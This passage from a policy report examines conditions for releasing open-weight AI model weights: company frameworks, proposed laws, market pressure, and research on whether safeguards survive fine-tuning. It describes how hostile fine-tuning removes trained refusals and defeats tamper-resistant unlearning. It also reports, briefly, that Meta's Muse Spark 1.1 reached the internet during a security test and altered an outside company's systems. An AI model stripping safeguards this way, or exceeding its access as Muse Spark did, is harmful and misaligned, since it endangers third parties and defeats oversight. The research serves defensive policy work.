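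The company calls this a hypothesis. A model that reasons well might work out what the developer removed, and there may be no clear boundary between dangerous and ordinary science. Tse and colleagues add that a model can use dangerous information that someone supplies later, for example through a search tool. They also mention attempts to confine selected abilities to a separate part of the model that the developer could withhold at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

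#### Stages and defenders

Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group, then widening to a monitored public service and possibly releasing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate stage, riskier than ordinary hosted access but less risky than public weights. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, so this stage suits its business, but it may still be a good idea.

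Early access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model into tools that detect attacks, and approved safety researchers could examine its internal workings. Monitored public access would show how people try to misuse the model before they have a copy without controls. Anthropic has also promised grants for safety research on its platform.

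These stages have to last long enough for people to learn from them. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, noted that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. But Thinking Machines argues that defenders' lessons will be out of date if the stages move too slowly. An eleven-day preview is probably too short for most research, but at the pace of 2026, several rivals may publish something better within a year.

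Thinking Machines has not yet had to use this process on a frontier model, and it admits that the policy is incomplete. It has not decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until then, "the most open option the evidence supports" is a sensible principle, but two careful people could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

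### Giving the decision to public bodies

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and write the testing methods. A developer might then have to present a safety case, a structured argument that states exactly what makes the model safe enough and supports each claim with evidence.

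The researchers want specialists in fields such as chemistry and biology to help design the tests. Their model is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether new chemistry affects the Chemical Weapons Convention. Institutes could also work with intelligence agencies to turn classified information about real attackers into guidance that does not reveal secrets.

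Most models could remain fully open under this scheme. If a model exceeded the threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let approved scientists download it, much as UK Biobank lets approved scientists use its medical data. Other people could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The sandbox is safer because downloaded weights can leak. The researchers conclude that if no arrangement is safe, the developer must not release the model at all.

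The researchers distrust voluntary rules because each company can judge the risks for itself. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might pose a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an R1 update that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk. But it shows that one company's caution achieves little if another can publish a similar model.

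Their other example is Meta, which published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to disclose one. Meta has since revised its rules, and Zhang lists it among the companies whose policies set capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that Meta acknowledges, in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2, that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. If Meta cannot rely on catching its mistakes after release, it needs to do more testing before publication, and outsiders need to see the results to know whether a model was below the threshold.

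### What developers actually test

Few developers of open-weight models have done the testing that researchers recommend. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the risks particular to open ones. It proposes an approach called proportional evaluation and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the proposed requirements PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

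The review predates Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so practice may have improved. But in July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, still described worst-case testing of open-weight models as uncommon. It added that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering attempts.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that tests involving fine-tuning need a lot of computing power, which makes them hard to repeat across the thousands of models on a site such as Hugging Face. The expense is a weaker reason for a frontier developer to skip these tests, since it has only a few models to test and has already spent far more on training them than the tests would cost.

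### A hypothetical model, strong in hacking and weak in biology

A developer could plausibly finish a model that matches the best closed systems at hacking but is well behind them in biology. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months.

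The Concordia AI and Zhipu framework applies because the model matches the frontier in one area of risk. The developer first trains the safeguards out of a test copy and measures what that copy can do in both fields. In biology, the developer also gives the copy relevant papers and a search tool, in case these make up for missing knowledge. If the copy still does poorly, the biology results alone would put the model in the green zone.

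Hacking would not. After publication, anyone could run the model in any setting, and all four tiers of actors could get it. Its ability matches that of the best closed systems even before an attacker improves it. Resilience depends on how fast software makers release fixes and their customers install them, and the recent evidence is discouraging. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates.

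The developer cannot average the ratings for the two fields, because both sets of abilities are in the same file and one red line is enough to suspend the release. The model is therefore at best yellow. If the leading closed developers offer this level of hacking ability only to vetted customers, red is the more natural rating, since the threshold for open weights is supposed to be lower than theirs. If they sell it to the general public with filters, yellow is still defensible. The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be, so the final choice is a matter of judgment.

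After a yellow verdict, the developer would offer hosted access to vetted security teams, and perhaps later to the public, while it continued to assess the weights. Publication would become easier to justify once defenders had fixed the flaws the model could find, or if a rival published an equally capable model first. The rival's release would lower the marginal risk, so the model could move to green even though nobody was safer.

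This case also exposes a gap in the framework's testing rules, which explicitly call for a third-party audit only if a model exceeds the best closed systems. A model that matched those systems at hacking would be more dangerous than any open-weight model published so far, yet the rules would call only for standardised tests and shared guidance.

Thinking Machines' policy would lead to a similar sequence of stages, perhaps with hosted fine-tuning before anyone could download the weights. The policy also proposes removing dangerous documents from the training data, but this would help least with hacking, the risk this developer most needs to reduce. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which customers want, so the developer could not easily remove the hacking ability without weakening the model's programming. Under *Beyond the Binary*, a safety institute would set the threshold,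 and the developer might let approved researchers use the model in a sandbox while the weights stayed private.

### Why none of the three schemes gives a number

None of these three documents contains a numerical cut-off for publication. Tse and colleagues refer to the earlier framework for their red lines and expect people who accept different levels of risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. Thinking Machines has left its criteria for later. *Beyond the Binary* leaves the criteria to the safety institutes and argues that the first priority is to learn what open-weight models can do in specific attacks.

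A developer that announced a numerical threshold in advance could not quietly move it as a launch date approached. But the threshold would be easy to get wrong. The two CyberGym scores reported for GLM-5.3 fall on either side of 84 percent, so a threshold there would have blocked the model on one score and allowed it on the other. Developers would also have an incentive to train a model to score just below the threshold on a known test. A more robust rule might combine several tests run by an outsider and require the developer to explain publicly any decision to publish a model that scores above the threshold.

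Even with better tests, failing to get a model to help with a weapon would prove little, because somebody with more time or skill than the testers might still manage it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang recounts. That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

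This objection applies most strongly to *Beyond the Binary*, which would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. A developer that must prove a powerful model is safe may never be able to publish it. *Beyond the Binary* replies that no approach can guarantee perfect safety and that its own would still reduce the risk substantially. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and a test cannot settle that.

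OpenAI faced this kind of decision with gpt-oss. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and OpenAI concluded in its report that publishing the model could add new biological capabilities. But other open-weight models did about as well on the test, and OpenAI published the weights. A company that put more emphasis on the first two findings could have kept them private.

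### Who can stop a release

Under the company schemes from Tse and colleagues and from Thinking Machines, the developer decides whether its own model is ready. Tse and colleagues recommend review boards, risk committees and, in some cases, outside auditors, but they do not give anyone outside the company a veto. They call for suspending a release in the red zone, but do not say who must order the suspension or what happens if the company refuses.

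*Beyond the Binary* calls for standards that governments would enforce. Its weakness is that the institutes it relies on have no power to enforce them today, as the release of Kimi K3 showed. Zhang found that the British and American governments had both recognised restrictions on release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but neither had created a clear procedure for imposing them. Laws could create one, but they would have drawbacks and raise legal difficulties.

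A company's promise to follow its own rules is useful mainly if outsiders can tell when it breaks them. To do that, they need to see the test results and the threshold, preferably before the company releases the weights. They also need to know which version of the model the company tested, because they can learn little about the version an attacker will run from tests of one that refuses harmful requests.

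### When a developer helps write its own standard

Three of the eight contributors to the Concordia AI and Zhipu framework work for Zhipu, so they have an interest in rules that the company's own models can meet. For example, the framework calls for third-party audits of models that exceed the best closed systems, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 trailed those systems in CAISI's assessment of its hacking ability.

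Tse and colleagues' claim about GLM-5.3 is more troubling. They write that Zhipu published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only source is Zhipu's own post on X of 14 August, two weeks before the company announced that the weights were available. A post from that date could show only what Zhipu planned to do.

The framework does not directly address the alleged conflict of interest. It describes Concordia AI as independent, and its acknowledgements mention workshops in Paris and Shanghai and feedback from outside researchers, including Stephen Casper, who also worked on the review that found so little adequate testing of open-weight models. Giving feedback does not mean these researchers approved the framework, and it does not record which suggestions its writers rejected.

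There are also good reasons to involve a developer. Zhipu's staff know how the company trains and releases models, and other Chinese developers may take a standard more seriously if a competitor helped write it. The framework also sets standards that Zhipu has not fully met. It calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and recommends publishing detailed evaluation data with the weights. GLM-5.3's model card falls short of that recommendation because it contains no safety results. Zhipu published the model before the framework existed, but that will not excuse the same omission in its next frontier release.

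## Conditions set by law or by bargain, and whether they would hold

Zhipu and Thinking Machines wrote their own rules for publishing weights, and either company can change or ignore its rules. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would bind developers more firmly. Most would write safety tests into law, but one would offer laboratories legal protection in exchange for open releases that pass a test.

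### Amodei's three measures

Dario Amodei published a post on Anthropic's website three days after the industry letter, when critics were accusing his company of wanting a ban to protect its business. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people likely to misuse a model are mostly not legitimate American businesses.

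Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Whether that state publishes the weights makes no difference to this fear, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones for this second group of dangers.

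He proposed three measures. America should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he believes lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips. And all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

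The measures on chips and distillation set no condition on publication. At most, they would delay when a developer beyond the reach of American law has a dangerous model to publish. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and of distilling Fable, according to The Straits Times. If both accusations are true, stricter enforcement might have slowed K3's development.

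American policy on chips has been inconsistent, however. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. In November the department moved against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Congress may go further in the annual defence bill. Critics of chip controls, cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, argue that cutting off sales mainly helps China's own chip industry to grow. That could be true over ten years even if the controls work over the next two.

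Mandatory testing is the only one of the three measures that would make publication conditional. Amodei wants models tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks, but would fully exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He would use the results to decide whether open models pose more risk, instead of deciding in advance. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government to take part. He thinks this might be possible for biological weapons, since China also has an interest in preventing such attacks, but he doesn't explain in the post how to bring it about.

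OpenAI took a similar position in September, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, with independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

### Why an equal test is harder for open models

A closed model can pass a safety test with the help of filters, identity checks and monitoring. Downloaded weights don't include these safeguards, so the developer of an open-weight model has to make the model itself safe enough to pass, which may mean making it worse at programming.

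Critics therefore read Amodei's neutral wording as a disguised ban. Masnick (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company just wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". Interconnects AI expected officials to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully better than GLM-5.2, GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks and others raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

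The reply is that the burden is unequal because the risks are unequal. A safeguard that any user can remove should count for less than one that stays on the developer's machines. By this reasoning, a fair test would examine each model in the form a determined attacker could obtain. This means testing a retrained copy of an open-weight model and testing a closed model's hosted service against skilled jailbreakers, with some allowance for the chance that someone steals the closed model's weights. An open-weight model with little ability in hacking or biology would pass as easily as a closed one.

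This reply is persuasive only if testers are equally sceptical of closed models. A tester who accepted a company's description of its monitoring without trying to evade it would favour closed developers for no good reason. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It argued that regulators should consider capability, risk and whether they can enforce a control, not just openness.

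Some opponents want a guarantee that no law will ever block an open release. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, pointed out that a law cannot give that guarantee and also deal with catastrophic risks. Legislators would still have to decide where to put the threshold, and a badly placed one could do most of the damage that Interconnects AI feared.

In August, by contrast, the Trump administration exempted open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defended the exemption on the ground that the developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and its hosting, so the government has somebody to hold accountable. This is a fair description of the situation after publication, but before publication the developer of an open-weight model normally has just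 as much control, and testing would be most useful then.

The exemption also leads to odd results. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* noted that Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. The decision to publish would exempt the newer model from the programme, even though publication would make any fault in it permanent.

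### Who could stop a release

Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objected more specifically that any regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it had gone through the process. This is a fair objection to rules that list particular tests, but a law that names an evaluator and lets it choose the tests would last longer.

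By early December members of Congress had proposed several such laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. (The SAFE AI Act is unrelated to SAFE, the incident exchange that Nvidia's alliance proposed.) MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act.

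| Bill | Who would test the model | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the company | The commerce secretary could block its release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |
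| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No test before release | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

The Kill Switch Act suits hosted models because it would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down other people's copies. The bill also covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may well earn less than that, so the bill might not cover a model with millions of users.

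The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar deadline in a framework built around CAISI, observing that such a requirement is only as binding as the evaluator's capacity allows. Once a developer had published a model's weights, a later finding would come too late to undo the release.

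Legislators could reverse the default for open weights and bar developers from publishing until the review is finished. But an understaffed agency could then block releases by being slow, and companies that depend on open models would be right to call that a ban. A better-funded evaluator would make either rule less dangerous. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes it as too small for the job.

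None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by about four months, they would by then be well beyond today's closed models. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw support in both parties but expected divided government to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain. In the meantime, leading AI companies have a voluntary accord with President Trump, signed in September, that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

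### The Manhattan Institute's bargain

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose an incentive instead of a prohibition. American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, laboratories that claim the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models passed an independent risk evaluation.

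The three scholars want this because China is ahead in open weights. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. Their licences are also more permissive. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of the Chinese models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of the American models. American companies publish open weights occasionally, when it suits them, so a business cannot plan around the next release.

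#### Eligibility

The duty to publish would fall only on laboratories that claim the safe harbour, so a company that valued its secrets more than the protection could decline. Anthropic would face the biggest change, because it had published no open-weight models when Masnick wrote about it in July. Moonshot and Zhipu would be outside the arrangement, so it could not restrain them and could only offer their customers an alternative.

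#### Schedule

A predictable release schedule would help a business choosing between Qwen and an American model, since it would know roughly when the next version was due. But developers would have to depart from the schedule when a model failed its evaluation, or they would be back to publishing on a fixed date regardless of the results.

The models would also have to be good enough to beat the Chinese competition, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals trying to copy the laboratory's best work. Gupta and his colleagues believe that such a zone exists, "even if it is narrow". It could shrink if a Chinese developer published a model with dangerous hacking ability, because an American model good enough to compete with it might fail the evaluation.

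#### Evaluator

Unlike developers under most schemes for conditional release, a laboratory under this one might prefer to fail the test. It could claim the antitrust protection, submit a model it had done little to make safe, and keep the weights private when the evaluator rejected the model. An independent evaluator would therefore need to judge the laboratory's effort as well as the model, and perhaps order the laboratory to submit a safer version by a set date. CAISI is an obvious candidate, but it would need more money for this work as well.

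#### Penalties

The natural penalty for missing a release is loss of the safe harbour, and how much that would hurt laboratories depends on how much they need it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports doubts from current and former antitrust officials. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

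The companies' own lawyers are apparently less confident. A contributor to Just Security reported that in-house counsel do not find the law clear enough to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security. The laboratories would therefore probably make some concession to get certainty, but the Justice Department could undermine the bargain by providing it without asking for anything in return. The department is reportedly considering updated guidance, and its current antitrust head has invited laboratories to bring him their concerns. With that guidance, companies would have much less reason to publish a valuable model in exchange for a safe harbour.

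Requiring laboratories to release models would avoid this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI transparency, argues that frontier laboratories should have to release small "analog" models. Smaller models would probably be safer to publish but would do little to win customers back from the best Chinese models.

### What the law already requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

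The Act exempts developers of most open models from some duties. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on the model's architecture and use, does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

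To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a properly open licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit a model to research or restrict its use above a certain scale. Kimi K3's special terms for companies with more than $20 million in revenue would therefore probably disqualify it, and the security review in GLM-5.3's licence might disqualify that model too. Inkling's Apache licence should qualify.

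For a frontier model this hardly matters, because the exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, because an efficiently trained model can be strong yet fall below the threshold, and so avoid these duties unless the Commission designates it. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about a third of the threshold amount.

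The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act, and its safety chapter is closer to conditional release than anything in American law. A signatory must decide in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, and release a model only if it is within that level. Its safeguards must be robust enough for the planned form of release, taking into account attacks such as fine-tuning. The code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, including keeping the weights private at first. But each company sets its own limit, so the code has the same weakness as the voluntary frameworks, although a regulator can question the company. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

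The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but once the weights are published, this would only stop further official downloads.

The rules on modified models leave another gap. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its "provider", with a developer's duties, only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This protects small companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. It also exempts a person who removes a frontier model's safeguards, because the House committees estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars, far less than a third of the original cost. Other laws may punish what that person does next, but nobody would have to test the altered copy before publishing it.

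#### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2024 and 2025 versions offered guidance without penalties. The 2025 version warned that a fault in an open model spreads to everything people build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones.

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public inside the country. A company that only publishes weights for others to download does not clearly fall under them. The government can still put pressure on Chinese developers without a published rule. The House committees cited reports that Beijing considered this kind of intervention to restrict overseas access to its most advanced models.

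#### American states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It has no separate rules for open weights and gives no official the power to stop a release. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

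New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on public frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Its effect on open weights will likewise depend on whether publication counts as deployment and which developers the law covers. A revenue threshold could leave the same gap for open models as in the Kill Switch Act.

The Senate draft that Stan reported in September would override these state laws, while the three bills compared by Hashim and colleagues would leave stronger state rules in place.

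### Whether a shared norm would hold

No law anywhere stops a developer from publishing a frontier model it judges safe by its own standards. Until one does, conditional release depends on developers holding back when they would rather publish.

#### The pressure to publish

An open-weight developer gains a good deal from being first. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that people around the world will adopt the best models, whichever country produces them. The derivatives they build then draw in more users. Alibaba's Qwen has more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute.

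A model's lead may not last long. GLM-5.3, which beat K3 on hacking tests, was available to download about a month after K3. If a model leads for only a month, two extra weeks of testing take up half that time.

Exclusive revenue from a hosted period before the weights are published partly offsets the loss. This may be why Moonshot, Zhipu and Mistral all chose hosted periods of between eleven days and three weeks without any agreement. But the revenue only rewards a developer for waiting. It gives the developer no reason to withhold a model that fails its tests, and the developer still expects to gain users by publishing.

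#### One release is enough

A norm against publishing dangerous models is also fragile because a single exception defeats much of its purpose. If five developers can each build such a model, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 59 percent. With ten developers it falls to 35 percent. In reality their decisions are linked, and one release probably makes others more likely, since a developer that sees a rival publish has less reason to wait and can truthfully claim that its own release adds little risk.

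Even if one developer breaks the norm, restraint by the others can still delay a dangerous release. If that developer is four months behind the leaders, the delay is up to four months. This makes a norm most valuable among the companies at the very front, which mostly keep their best models closed already.

A formal agreement among competitors could violate American antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that regulators or courts may treat a joint commitment to slow development as an illegal agreement to restrict output. A promise among rivals to withhold weights until they pass a test might raise the same problem. The antitrust agencies' 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats helps with technical cooperation but does not necessarily cover the timing of releases. A norm would be legally safer if each company adopted it separately, or if the Manhattan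 Institute's safe harbour were broad enough to cover joint release standards. A safe harbour that broad would, however, protect agreements that delay the releases the institute wants.

#### Hosts and cloud companies

If the commercial hosts and the few sites that distribute weights refused to carry a model without published safety tests, its developer would lose most of its audience. Hosts could also refuse copies stripped of their licence terms or safeguards.

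The conduct of cloud hosts in 2026 gives little reason to expect them to wait and examine a model's weights before offering it. The providers that offered K3 on the day Moonshot published it could not have examined the downloaded weights for long. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, signed the industry letter. A host that waits while its competitors go ahead loses customers, so hosts face the same competitive pressure as developers, on a smaller scale.

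Governments could solve it for them, since a cloud company has an address, large assets and a lot to lose. But hosts control access only to models that are hard to run elsewhere. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3-Flash, which built a working exploit in Anthropic's test, needs only about a fifth as much memory as K3.

#### What could sustain restraint

The first reason for optimism is that safety was probably a stronger motive than revenue for the delays to gpt-oss and GLM-5.3. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short of safety standards. These pauses show that companies will give up some revenue when their reputations are at stake. They are weaker evidence about open weights, because a closed developer can resume sales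 once it has fixed the problem, and because the pauses followed embarrassing incidents.

Customers care about some kinds of safety more than others. A company that builds an agent on an open-weight model doesn't want outsiders to hijack it. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times more likely to be hijacked than those built on GPT-5 or Opus 4, and a buyer who sees that figure may choose another model. Customers have less reason to care about misuse, because the victims are usually strangers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the House committees that they choose models for performance, cost, latency and flexibility, according to Uren. None of these criteria would penalise a developer whose model helps criminals attack others.

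That leaves national regulators, and only a few governments would need to act because few countries have developers that publish weights near the frontier. The EU can already fine Mistral, and the US government could stop an American release if Congress passed one of the pending bills. The Chinese government has the most influence over the strongest open-weight developers. It has its own reasons to prevent biological attacks and keep hacking tools from criminals, but it also gains influence abroad when the rest of the world builds on Chinese models.

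A norm of waiting two or three weeks while outsiders test a model therefore looks sustainable, since it is a small burden on developers and some already follow half of it. A developer that withheld a model because it failed the tests would lose its place in the market, and few companies will accept that voluntarily for long. An American law could require it, but Moonshot and Zhipu would face a similar rule only if Beijing imposed one.

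## Whether safeguards survive release

Conditional release is most useful if the safeguards a model had when it passed its tests still work after people download and modify it. Trained refusals, the most common safeguard, have a poor record of surviving such changes. Models that never learned the dangerous material have done much better, but the published tests used models several hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.

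### Refusals and attempts to harden them

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and several co-authors, showed that further training by somebody else can undo this. The paper tested Meta's Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an API. Harmful training data undid the models' safety training, and common, harmless data also weakened it, though less. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records may therefore damage the model's refusals by accident, and it passes the damage on if it publishes the result.

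Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

Researchers then tried to build safeguards that would survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presented a method called TAR. It begins with unlearning, or training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. TAR trains the model so that its internal activity resembles random noise when it processes text about weapons, while its handling of other text stays the same. The developer then trains the model further to try to keep later fine-tuning from restoring the lost knowledge.

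The TAR team measured the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and hacking knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25 percent, the same as guessing. The team reported that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights stayed near that level through up to 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, in tests against 28 simulated attackers. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) Another group's method, RepNoise, seemed to protect refusals equally well. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions.

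Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, checked the claims made for RepNoise and TAR and found that they depended heavily on how the original teams had run their tests. For RepNoise, they kept the published model, code, data and settings, and ran the attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. This alone could make the defence fail. TAR had the same weakness. Results also varied when they used different training software, adjusted the settings slightly or changed the format of the test questions. In some cases, a model's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, was unrelated to whether it had lost that knowledge.

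*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* does not dismiss the two methods, which may still make attacks harder, but its peer-reviewed abstract warns "against over-reliance on such methods in their current state". The conference abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps, well short of 5,000. The episode shows the risk in any release rule that lets a developer choose its own durability test. An honest company could run one version of an attack, see its safeguard hold, and publish a model that a slightly different version would break.

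Later work has largely reached the same conclusions about safeguards that developers add after the main training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning tends to obscure dangerous knowledge without removing it, and researchers have restored it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why these defences erode under continued training, used models with between 3 and 13 billion weights, so even recent studies involve models that are small by 2026 standards.

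### Why removing refusals matters more in larger models

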